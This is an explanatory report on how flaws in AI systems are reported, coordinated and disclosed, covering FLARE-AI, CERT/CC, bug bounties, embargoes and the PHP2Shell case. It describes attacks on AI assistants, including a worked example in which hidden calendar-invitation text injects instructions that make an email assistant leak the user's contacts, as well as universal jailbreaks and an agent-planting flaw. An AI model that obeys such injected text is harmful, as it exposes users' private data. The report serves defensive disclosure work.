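Telling vendors one at a time is also becoming riskier. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026), Anthropic increasingly sees different people and models find the same software bugs, and it no longer expects a reported bug to stay private for months. An attacker may exploit a shared flaw before the finder has told every affected vendor.

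### Twelve reporting systems compared

For FLARE-AI, their shared form for flaw reports, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems. Some belong to AI developers, some to coordinators such as CERT/CC, and some to public databases of AI failures. The systems require a finder to answer between four and 20 questions. The table shows seven of them, including the only three that accept anonymous reports.

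| System | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports? | Whose products? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security form | 4 | 7 | No | OpenAI's |
| Anthropic's form on HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Anthropic's |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes | Anyone's |
| Google's AI bounty | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Google's |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Anyone's |
| MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI | 15 | 53 | No | Anyone's |
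| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | Anyone's |

The researchers looked at these forms between July 2025 and January 2026, before OpenAI opened its safety bounty, so some details will have changed. They identified five problems:

- **Finders don't know where to go.** Many AI researchers hadn't heard of OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, and even fewer knew about coordinators. They were also unsure whether they could stay anonymous or publish later.
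- **The systems cover different things and classify them differently.** Google, for example, defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three in its bounty. Several databases have their own lists of harms, which makes it hard to move a report from one to another.
- **Forms leave out details that recipients need.** Only CERT/CC and Google ask about the finder's plans to publish, although recipients use this to decide how urgent a report is.
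- **Reports rarely reach other affected companies.** Eight of the 12 systems have some process for sharing reports or coordinating with others. Three of the eight belong to AI developers, but a developer can have such a process without ever using it to warn a competitor.
- **Finders get little help when the evidence itself is illegal.** Only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on sexual images of children.

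Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, mostly in North America and Europe. Academics were the largest group, with 14, and the others included staff of AI developers, bounty platforms, coordinators and incident databases. People who find flaws wanted a short form, because a long one would discourage them from reporting, while people who receive reports wanted more detail, such as whether the finder had already told another company.

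### One report's path through FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI is a free, open-source website. It is meant to satisfy both groups by requiring six answers and showing further questions only when they are relevant. The longest version has about 30 fields.

Suppose a researcher discovers that hidden text in a calendar invitation can make an email assistant send the user's contacts to a stranger. She has tested assistants from two firms, and the attack worked on both. On one, it worked in 40 of 200 attempts.

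FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm? She answers no, because she used only test accounts.
2. Could someone with bad intent use it? She answers yes.
3. Does it involve sexual images of children, real or synthetic? She answers no.

Her answers make this a vulnerability report. If she had answered yes to the third question, the website would have stopped the report and directed her to the appropriate authorities. Stopping the report keeps illegal images out of the system, but the developer then doesn't hear about the flaw through FLARE-AI. Some child safety experts suggested also accepting a second report without the images or detailed descriptions, so the developer would at least have learned that its model had a problem.

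Next come the details. The paper's technical appendix lists six core fields, which she might fill in like this:

| Core field | Her answer |
|---|---|
| Reporter | Her email address |
| System | Both assistants, with version numbers |
| Type of flaw | Prompt injection |
| Description | Text in an invitation makes the assistant send out the user's contacts |
| Impact | Loss of privacy |
| Time | The date and time of her tests |

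The paper is inconsistent about anonymity. It describes contact details as optional, but this list includes a "reporter identifier". A finder may be able to use an identifier that doesn't reveal who they are, but someone who fears being sued would want to be certain of that.

Because the flaw could help an attacker, the form also has fields for the access an attacker would need and what they might be trying to achieve. She can add her success rate, the steps to reproduce the attack and her plans to publish. The website shows her the usage policies of the products she selected, so she can say which rule the behaviour may break. If she doesn't know something, such as which model an assistant uses, she can choose "unknown".

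FLARE-AI then produces a JSON-LD file with a standard label on each answer, so a company's software can find the affected product and the success rate without a person copying them from an email. The format can also link a product's name to its developer and version. FLARE-AI's designers plan to convert each report into the format its recipient already uses.

Finally, the website suggests recipients, and she decides which of them to use. With full routing, her report might reach these organisations:

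| Recipient | What it would get | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| The two firms that sell the assistants | The full report, including the steps to reproduce the attack | Stop the assistant from sending data while it reads invitations |
| The developers of the underlying models, if she knows them | The full report, with the model, version and access channel | Train the models to resist this kind of text |
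| CERT/CC | A version in its own format, with her publication plans and the known affected companies | Look for other vendors and arrange a joint release |
| AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities | Only what is safe to publish | Add the case to its records, so that others can look for similar flaws |

The main weakness of the routing is its first step, in which FLARE-AI selects developers by the products that the finder names. If a third firm's assistant has the same flaw but the finder never tested it, FLARE-AI is unlikely to suggest that firm. The paper's sample report, which describes the method that recovered one layer of OpenAI's models, has this problem. It names OpenAI as the only developer to tell, although Google also had to change its programming interface because of that work. The sample is only an example of the format, but a real finder could easily leave out a company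 in the same way.

### What the designers have tested

Security researchers used early versions of FLARE-AI to report flaws they had found before. They found some terms confusing and wanted an "unknown" option and a way to explain each file they uploaded. The designers fixed these problems. The sessions are reasonable evidence that people who already know how to report flaws can use the form.

Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads people to report more flaws, helps recipients sort reports faster or gets flaws fixed sooner. Longpre and colleagues leave these questions for later research. A fair test could randomly assign finders with comparable flaws to FLARE-AI or to the companies' own forms, then count how many affected vendors received a usable report and how long each took to fix the flaw.

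The designers also worked closely with the organisations they wanted as recipients, and employees of CERT/CC and Google co-wrote the paper. Their involvement probably made the form more useful to these organisations, but it also means that the organisations' approval of it isn't independent.

FLARE-AI's public demo opened on 1 July 2026. Zhu and colleagues explained that it could deliver reports to only a few organisations at that stage. For the rest, it gives the finder a file to download and a list of suggested recipients, so the finder still has to do most of the sending. It also has a directory of 15 reporting systems that explains when to use each one.

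Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes VINCE, the online platform where CERT/CC works on cases with finders and vendors, as one of FLARE-AI's reporting pathways. There doesn't appear to be any public information on how many people have used FLARE-AI since its launch, or on whether a report sent through it has led to a fix.

### What a coordinator adds

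Unlike FLARE-AI, CERT/CC can look for affected companies that the finder doesn't know about. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI security response team at CERT/CC's parent institute, points out that someone who spots a problem in one model usually isn't checking whether other vendors' products share it. Specialists will review each report from FLARE-AI and, if they think it warrants action, contact the affected developers and the firms that build on their models. CERT/CC can also assign CVE numbers and publish a note about the flaw, so that customers hear about it as well as vendors.

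CERT/CC staff published lessons from their AI cases in 2024. Longpre and colleagues cite that work as a sign that coordinators have begun to handle AI flaws through their normal process, although AI researchers still make little use of coordinators. CERT/CC originally drew up its list of common disclosure problems for internet-connected household and industrial devices. It later recognised that many of the same problems arise with AI, and it now marks which ones do. An AI developer that has never worked with a coordinator can therefore learn from industries that have.

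A coordinator also saves other people's time. Suppose finders send 20 reports through a router, each to 12 companies, and only one report is genuine. This is about the rate that curl's bounty had reached when it closed. If checking a report takes an hour, the companies will spend

20 × 12 = 240 hours

to find one real flaw. If a coordinator checks the 20 reports first and passes on only the genuine one, the total is

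20 + 12 = 32 hours.

But the coordinator has to provide 20 of those hours itself, and CERT/CC may struggle to do so. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the monthly number of serious vulnerabilities in the CVE catalogue rose to more than 3.5 times the previous record after AI companies began using their strongest models to look for bugs.

In 2026 the US government set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities that AI finds in software, such as a bug in curl. It is not meant for jailbreaks or other flaws in the AI itself. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, companies take part voluntarily, and Gold Eagle also uses VINCE to disclose the flaws it receives. Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts consider the government's promises for Gold Eagle overblown, though it could help organisations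 decide what to patch first. If it brings in many software bugs, reports about AI products may get less attention.

CERT/CC's methods also suit some AI flaws better than others. The calendar attack leaks private data, and several vendors can reproduce it and fix it in their applications. Biased answers from a chatbot would be much harder for a security team to assess, and probably wouldn't get a CVE number.

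### The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like a new organisation to specialise in flaws in AI models, particularly jailbreaks. It would have four jobs:

1. Accept reports all year from users and researchers, after verifying who they are.
2. Grade every report by one published standard, with help from outside specialists.
3. Tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the developers a limited period to fix the flaw.
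4. Pay and credit the finder, help them publish, and release figures on how often each model fails and how long its developer takes to fix it.

Finders would still sign a non-disclosure agreement, but a narrower one. They could describe their work in general terms once the developers had fixed the flaw or the agreed period had ended. The agreement would keep harmful answers and complete prompts secret, but allow finders to tell governments and other affected developers.

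The clearinghouse would also help developers share repairs. For example, it could store a collection of jailbreaks that every developer could use to train its classifiers. This could be more useful than passing on one prompt at a time, because a classifier needs to recognize a method, not just one wording of it.

The three designs differ mainly in how much work they take off the finder and how much they need to know:

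| | Router such as FLARE-AI | Coordinator such as CERT/CC | Proposed clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who looks for other affected products? | The finder | The coordinator | The clearinghouse |
| Does it check reports? | No | Yes | Yes, and it grades their severity |
| Does it keep reports? | Not by default | Yes | Yes |
| Does it pay finders? | No | No | Yes, with developers' money |
| Which flaws suit it best? | Any kind | Security flaws | Jailbreaks |
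| Does it exist? | As a demo | Yes, since 1988 | No |

The proposed clearinghouse would help finders the most, but it would be hard to set up. It would publish figures that might embarrass the developers paying for the bounties, so it would need funding that no single developer could withdraw. Verifying every finder's identity would help keep dangerous jailbreaks away from attackers, but it would also exclude people who need to stay anonymous, such as an employee who has noticed a flaw in a competitor's product or a researcher in a country where testing is legally risky.

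The three designs could work together. A finder could fill in FLARE-AI's form and send it to CERT/CC if private data was leaking, or to a clearinghouse if the problem was a universal jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call FLARE-AI a first step towards the organisation they have in mind. If a security flaw affects several vendors, sending a FLARE-AI report to CERT/CC already looks better than writing to each vendor separately, because the specialists there may identify affected vendors that the finder has missed.

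### Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

Developers can also warn each other without an outsider's help. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use it routinely to exchange jailbreaks and fixes, much as makers of self-driving cars share crash data.

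An agreement like this gives companies somewhat more reason to warn each other. A company that tells its rivals about a jailbreak can expect warnings in return, and it doesn't have to negotiate confidentiality each time. Members can also share material that would be too dangerous to publish, such as a complete prompt that gets a model to help with weapons.

However, each company decides what to pass on, and a member could benefit from the others' warnings while contributing few of its own. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the public to know how much the members use the channel. Without such figures, a finder who reports a jailbreak to OpenAI can't assume that Google will hear about it. Companies outside the forum, including most small firms that build on other developers' models, may hear nothing. Outside reporting is therefore still needed, though the agreement is a useful addition to it.

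### AI developers in the CVE programme

AI developers also have a formal role in the CVE programme. OpenAI is a CVE Numbering Authority for its own products and services. Anthropic became one on 28 July 2026, according to *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026). Johannes Clos of the EU agency ENISA had named Anthropic as a candidate in April because it was already finding vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

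Their new role mostly concerns flaws that AI companies find in other people's software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out rules for a six-month trial in which such companies can assign numbers to flaws they discover. If an AI company's model finds a bug in a free library, a person has to validate the finding, and the company has to check whether somebody has already reported the bug and provide evidence that others can reproduce. If the library's maintainers are a numbering authority themselves, the AI company may not assign a number. If they aren't, it has to tell them that they can get a number from an authority of their choice, and may assign one itself after 72 hours if nobody else has.

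These rules deal sensibly with cases where several finders report the same flaw to different organisations, which can also happen with AI flaws. They would help if many AI products used the same faulty library, because the vendors could all refer to one CVE number.

CVE numbers help much less with a jailbreak or prompt injection that works on several companies' models. OpenAI's CVE policy excludes jailbreaks and most flaws on its own servers, whereas EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, has a CVE number. If an assistant from each company had the same flaw, someone searching the catalogue might find only Microsoft's entry and conclude that OpenAI's product was safe. The CVE programme could reduce this problem by asking every numbering authority to follow the same rule for hosted products.

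### Leaks, refusals and small developers

Any system that tells many companies about a flaw before they fix it also gives many people the chance to leak it. If each recipient has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak among *n* recipients is

1 − 0.99^n.

That is about 3 percent for three recipients and 26 percent for 30. A finder using FLARE-AI may be able to choose from dozens of recipients, so it makes sense to send the full details only to organisations that can fix the flaw or coordinate a fix. The designers' plan to give incident databases only public information follows this principle.

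A central store of unpatched flaws would be an even more attractive target, since an attacker who broke into it could use the flaws against many products at once. FLARE-AI avoids this by not storing reports centrally. But copies still end up in the recipients' systems, and FLARE-AI will send some of them by email. The technical appendix also describes ways for recipients to search for reports and retrieve them in bulk, which would require someone to store them, so FLARE-AI may become a more attractive target as its designers add features.

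A router that keeps no reports can't compare a new one with earlier ones, so every recipient has to remove duplicates itself. The security researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted warned that people could flood the system with slight variations of one prompt, and suggested software that recognises reports with the same meaning. CERT/CC or a clearinghouse could remove the duplicates once for everyone, provided it protected its records well.

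FLARE-AI also can't make anyone act. A company can decline to receive its reports or leave them unread, and the tool doesn't produce the incident reports that regulators require. A coordinator has more influence because it can publish a flaw if the vendor doesn't respond. Anthropic relies on this influence when it finds bugs in other people's software. Help Net Security reports that from January 2027, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator if a maintainer hasn't answered within 15 days, down from 30. Threatening to publish is much riskier when the flaw is a jailbreak that helps people build weapons, so a clearinghouse might have to rely on its figures about slow developers instead.

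A government could give such a system more authority. El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas* reports that a US bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for reporting AI flaws and maintain a central database. Government backing might get more developers to take part, but the database would need the same protection as any other store of unpatched flaws.

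Small developers could benefit most from shared reporting but also find it the hardest to handle. A three-person firm that sells an email assistant is unlikely to hear about a flaw through industry contacts, so a report routed to it may be its only warning. But Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that large companies can more easily afford to connect their systems to machine-readable reports. The small firm might receive the same file as Google but have no one who knows how to use it.

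A coordinator could help by sending such firms a plain explanation and a suggested fix, and by limiting how much it sends at once. Similarly, when Anthropic finds many bugs in one open-source project, it agrees on a manageable rate with the maintainers before sending the reports. The developer of the underlying model could also help, because it knows which firms rent the model, including many that no outside directory lists. It could warn them all when a flaw in the model puts their products at risk.

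## When and how much to publish

However many companies receive a flaw report, somebody has to decide when the public should hear about the flaw and in how much detail. There are four main options:

- **Publish immediately.** Users can protect themselves at once, but attackers learn about the flaw as soon as the vendor does.
- **Publish after an embargo.** The finder stays quiet for an agreed period while the vendor prepares a fix.
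- **Publish without the technique.** The finder describes what the flaw does and how often it works, but not how to trigger it.
- **Say nothing.** Only the finder and the vendor ever know.

A finder can combine these, for example by waiting 60 days and then publishing everything except the working prompt.

An embargo is meant to give defenders a head start over attackers, but it works only if few other people know about the flaw, a fix exists or soon will, and users will get that fix. If attackers have already found the flaw, secrecy mostly keeps their victims uninformed. If nobody can fix it, an embargo only postpones the decision about what to publish. Users who never get the fix will be in more danger once the embargo ends.

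### Four cases

| Flaw | Do few others know it? | Does a fix exist? | Will users receive it? | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug in a hosted assistant | Often | Usually | Yes, all at once | Short embargo, then full details |
| Universal jailbreak of a hosted model | Doubtful if it combines published techniques | Partly: variations may still work | Yes | Embargo, then results without working prompts |
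| Flaw in downloadable weights | Varies | Only for new copies | Only if they replace or protect their copy | Warn the people who run the model, and leave out what mainly helps attackers |
| Harmful behaviour that users could avoid | Many users may have met it already | Sometimes, after retraining | Yes, if the model is hosted | Publish quickly |

Embargoes work best for bugs in hosted products. In 2026 Zenity Labs found AgentForger, a flaw in ChatGPT's Workspace Agents that let a single phishing link set up an AI agent inside a victim's organisation, with a real employee's access. OpenAI had fixed it by 8 June, and The Hacker News covered it on 24 July. Customers had nothing to install, so the weeks of secrecy after the fix probably exposed few of them to new attacks. But a fix doesn't necessarily remove an agent that an attacker has already planted, and customers who haven't heard of the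 flaw have no reason to look for one. Once a vendor has fixed a hosted product, it therefore needs a good reason to delay disclosure any further.

Some of the harm from a universal jailbreak is permanent, because nobody can take back instructions for a weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it unsafe to post a powerful jailbreak on social media, because people could use it to collect dangerous information before the developer blocks it. Secrecy protects less if the jailbreak is as easy to rediscover as the ones FAR.AI found for Grok 4.5 by combining published techniques. Even then, publishing the exact combination saves attackers from having to search for it.

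Delaying publication of a flaw in downloadable weights gives the companies that host the model time to add their own protections, but some downloaded copies will stay vulnerable whenever the finder publishes. How much to publish depends on who can use the details. A working jailbreak prompt mostly helps attackers, but if a certain phrase activates a backdoor, the people running the model need that phrase to block it.

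An embargo makes least sense when there is no attacker. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to 20 people a day, and half of them would ignore the advice if they had read a warning. A 60-day embargo would leave 600 people to act on advice they could have avoided:

20 × 0.5 × 60 = 600.

The warning gives criminals almost nothing they can use. But it may be wrong, so a finder should still ask the developer to check the result, which might take a few days.

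### Transluce's disclosure policy

Transluce, one of the four organisations OpenAI chose as embedded assessors, has a written rule that separates these cases. It published version 1.0 of its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* on 27 August 2026. The AEF-1 standard requires outside evaluators to have such a policy and follow it.

Transluce divides flaws into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws. A reproducible flaw is a security vulnerability if it meets three conditions:

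1. It is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
2. Malicious people could exploit it to cause concrete harm soon, and it would give them meaningful help.
3. A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Transluce generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability before publishing it. Security vulnerabilities include traditional flaws, such as data leaks, and a small minority of weaknesses in safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks and those that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. If the product is publicly available, Transluce generally waits no more than 60 days to publish, unless both sides agree to a longer period and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw. It may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same flaw.

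Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot. Under Transluce's policy, a finder would have had to decide after 60 days whether Microsoft was trying hard enough to deserve more time. Publishing then would have put pressure on Microsoft, but it would also have shown attackers how to read companies' files.

Behavioural flaws include sycophancy, deception, hate speech and bad responses to people in a mental health crisis. Transluce decides case by case whether to publish these flaws and whether to give the developer advance notice. It asks whether a specific fix is feasible or whether the flaw is an unsolved scientific problem, and whether the developer is likely to fix it during the waiting period. It also asks whether secrecy would make the public safer. If publication would help people choose a safer product and do little to help malicious actors, Transluce has a reason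 not to wait.

The policy has five exceptions:

- **Information hazards.** These are facts that would foreseeably do more harm than good if they became public, such as details that help someone make a chemical weapon. Transluce may withhold them, especially if nobody can patch the system, or give them only to the developer.
- **Evaluation integrity.** Transluce may keep back some of its attack prompts, so that it can later check whether the developer fixed the whole problem or just blocked the examples in the report.
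- **Uncooperative vendors.** A vendor may lose its advance notice if it has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor, or if it has repeatedly retaliated against researchers.
- **Binding agreements.** An agreement that gives Transluce special access may prevent it from following the policy. It then tries to keep to the spirit of the policy.
- **Privacy.** Transluce may remove sensitive personal information.

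The policy is right not to set one deadline for every flaw, but it gives Transluce a lot of discretion. The third condition in the definition of a security vulnerability is particularly awkward, because a dangerous jailbreak of an open-weight model may have no feasible fix and so wouldn't qualify, however much it helps an attacker. Transluce would have to rely on the exception for information hazards to handle it safely.

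The exception for uncooperative vendors is understandable, because a finder shouldn't have to risk a lawsuit. But advance notice mainly protects the vendor's users, who aren't responsible for the vendor's retaliation. A finder who fears the vendor could send the report through a coordinator such as CERT/CC instead of publishing without notice.

### Non-disclosure agreements that outlast the fix

Transluce limits how long it will stay silent, but people who join AI developers' biology bounties usually can't. Under Anthropic's agreement, participants must keep jailbreaks confidential even after the company has fixed them, along with the test questions, details of the classifiers, information about the models and the names of other participants. Without permission, they may say publicly only that the programme exists and that they belong to it. Anthropic may keep, share and publish the data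 they submit indefinitely.

OpenAI's agreement for the GPT-5.5 biology bounty was similarly broad and covered communications as well as findings. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned that bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Participants still have to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. The test questions and answers may themselves be dangerous. Details of a classifier could help attackers, and a blocked jailbreak may still work after a small change or on another company's model. Participation is also voluntary.

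But these reasons don't justify keeping everything secret forever. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the agreements do more to protect the companies' reputations than to protect the public. If participants can't say that they found a jailbreak or how long it took to fix, neither governments nor customers can tell how often the safeguards fail. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". In ordinary coordinated disclosure, finders can publish after an embargo of a few months.

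The agreements may also drive away skilled testers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite users of the forum Hacker News who criticised OpenAI's terms, including one who was interested in the work but found the agreement "a lot to ask". A few forum comments can't show how many people stay away, but many jailbreakers already publish on X without giving the developer advance notice. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may prefer to sell a jailbreak on the black market. That is a good argument for paying bounties, but it doesn't show that bounties must require permanent silence.

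Anthropic is much more open about other flaws. It has told people who report ordinary vulnerabilities that it fully supports their right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. It makes a similar offer to people who find ways to get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Biology may deserve more caution, but the narrower agreement that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would at least let a participant write, "I found a universal jailbreak in March, and the company blocked it in May."

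### AI and the 90-day deadline

Many finders give vendors up to 90 days before they publish, a practice that Google's Project Zero team popularised. Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, argues in the conference talk *The 90 day disclosure policy is dead* that this no longer works. Anand says the deadline made sense when it was hard to find bugs and even harder to write exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. Language models have made both much easier.

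The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes two cases from a security researcher. In April 2026, he reported a flaw that let people buy things from an online shop for nothing, and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. He also compared the code of React, a popular tool for building websites, before and after some security patches. With a language model's help, he had a working exploit in 30 minutes, which used to take experienced people days.

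His other examples come from Linux. An AI scan that took about an hour found Copy Fail, a flaw that gave attackers full control of nearly every version of Linux released since 2017. Iranian attackers were using it within days of publication. A week after Copy Fail became public, Hyunwoo Kim and Linux distributors agreed to a five-day embargo on another flaw, Dirty Frag. Other people who had independently found the same class of flaw published within hours, before any distributor had a patch.

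Anand picked these cases to support his argument, so they don't show what happens to a typical flaw. But simple arithmetic shows why rediscovery matters. If other people find a flaw independently and at a steady average rate of *r* per day, the chance that at least one finds it during an embargo of *t* days is

1 − e^(−rt).

| Average rate of rediscovery | Found again within 30 days | Found again within 90 days |
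|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 8% | 22% |
| Once every 30 days | 63% | 95% |

At the slower rate, a 90-day embargo will usually hold. At the faster rate, it will almost certainly fail, and even a 30-day embargo will fail more than half the time. Real discoveries probably arrive in bursts, because many people point the same new model at the same popular software. Some of the other finders will be honest, so not every rediscovery leads to an attack.

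Anthropic now aims to publish details of flaws it finds in other people's software after 30 days if they are critical or high-severity and after 45 days otherwise, or once a patch is out if that happens sooner. It can wait longer for a compelling security reason. According to Bureau of AI's *Anthropic's 30-Day AI Vulnerability Disclosure Guide*, the previous limit for serious flaws was 90 days, and the change applies to reports made from 1 January 2027. These deadlines don't apply to flaws that outsiders report in Anthropic's own products.

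### PHP2Shell

The biggest test of an embargo in 2026 involved PHP, a free programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites. Two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives the history of the flaws, and Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) reports when the leaks occurred.

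| Date (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer sees the first signs of one flaw, but nobody finds a way to exploit it |
| 11 August 2026 | The security firm Calif and OpenAI separately report the same underlying flaw |
| 24 August | The security firm Wiz reports further ways to attack it |
| 17 October | Somebody tries an exploit on one of Amazon's decoy servers |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE numbers begin to spread online |
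| 20 October, 19:30 | The PHP project moves the release forward by a day |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its exploit by mistake |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, a software security company, releases a version containing the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | The agreed time for the PHP project's release |

The first assumption behind an embargo had failed before the leak. Calif and OpenAI reported the flaw on the same day, but Calif was using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in an OpenAI programme, so Wiz's independent work is better evidence that others could find it. Somebody outside the group also seems to have known. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* reports that the attempt on 17 October came through an anonymising network, and that Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned about the flaw.

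The third assumption also failed. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Tom's Hardware) reports that 73 percent of PHP installations ran unsupported versions. The security group Cisco Talos suggested that about half of vulnerable systems might never receive a patch (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). Even a perfect embargo would have left those systems exposed when it ended.

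Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) reports that attackers became much more active soon after the patches came out. But Anand's 30 minutes would be a poor estimate here. One researcher told TechRadar that most of the public exploits didn't work reliably, because servers place code at random locations in memory, a protection that attackers have to get past.

A fixed deadline would have been hard to choose. The release came 71 days after the first August reports, within the traditional 90-day deadline. A 30-day limit would have expired on 10 September, nearly six weeks before the patch. OpenAI said the wait was long because the repair was difficult and required major changes to PHP's engine, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*.

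However, the maintainers had also struggled with the flaw since 2024. They had several possible repairs, each with drawbacks, and couldn't agree on one. The PHP Foundation called the delay "a structural failure". An earlier deadline might have seemed unreasonable, because the maintainers didn't know then that anyone could exploit the flaw. But it might also have forced a decision while far fewer people had tools that could turn the flaw into an attack.

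A better rule would set a maximum period and end the embargo early if secrecy stops working. OpenAI proposed something like this after the PHP release. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes its five stages:

1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw and build a fix, using AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Organisations that need time to prepare protections get advance notice.
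3. Governments join the response.
4. The maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
5. The patch comes out, and the group helps people install it.

The group would reconsider the timetable if attackers began to use the flaw, details leaked, a public patch revealed the flaw, or work on the fix stalled. OpenAI hasn't decided how long the secrecy should last, and has asked maintainers and others for advice. It has also asked whether governments or operators should ever use a flaw to patch their own systems after losing administrative access to them.

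Hosted AI products need less time before disclosure than PHP did. TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* cites an estimate by Gunnar Hellekson, a Red Hat executive, that Fortune 500 companies take over 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw. The developer of a hosted assistant can protect every customer with one update, and attackers can't compare the old and new code on its servers. For most flaws in such products, 90 days is therefore too long. A developer that needs months to retrain a model can often block the known technique first.

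### Trust between people who keep the secret

AI can speed up the search for flaws and some of the repair work, but people still have to agree on a fix and decide whom to tell. At PHP, AI helps validate and group reports, while a person makes every decision and works on every patch. Emily Fox of Red Hat, a Linux distributor, argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (2026) for keeping coordinated disclosure because AI's speed can't override the need for a process built on people and trust.

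Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* blames much of the trouble over PHP on companies that raced to break the news. The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a set of labels for who may see information. No law enforces these labels, so they depend on each participant's restraint. When one company publishes early to attract attention, other companies' customers stay exposed for extra hours. Space Rogue (2026), in *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit*, makes the same complaint about another flaw. His employer, Semgrep, had prepared protections for its customers, but other companies published about six hours early, before the vendor had released its patch.

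Akamai, Red Hat and Semgrep benefit from advance notice because it lets them prepare their products before the public hears about a flaw, but they may still be right about the danger of early publication. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, has defended his company's early release. He made the decision after talking to several other researchers, and gave the fix to everyone instead of just his customers. But most PHP users were still waiting for their own patch, and attackers could study Chainguard's.

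Some people who spread the news didn't know it was secret. One of the first people to post the CVE numbers was a self-employed consultant whose contact had said there was no embargo. That contact had heard the same from someone else. A clear label on the original message might have prevented this leak, though it wouldn't have stopped someone who wanted to publish the news first.

Secrecy also burdens the people who have to maintain it. Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, points out that volunteers working under an embargo can't use their public code repository, their usual automatic tests or help from the wider community. They also have to remember who knows what about each flaw. He thinks most leaks happen because somebody forgets a step, and he wants more projects to follow curl in handling less serious flaws publicly, though he admits that he is speculating about the results.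 AI vendors could try the same approach with jailbreaks that produce only rude or easily found answers, which would leave more time for the dangerous ones.

An embargo on a flaw in one hosted assistant may involve only the finder and the vendor, so it is relatively easy to keep. If a universal jailbreak works on ten developers' models, a leak is much more likely. The finder could start by giving each developer only what it needs to block the technique, and share the full prompts only with developers that can't reproduce the problem without them.
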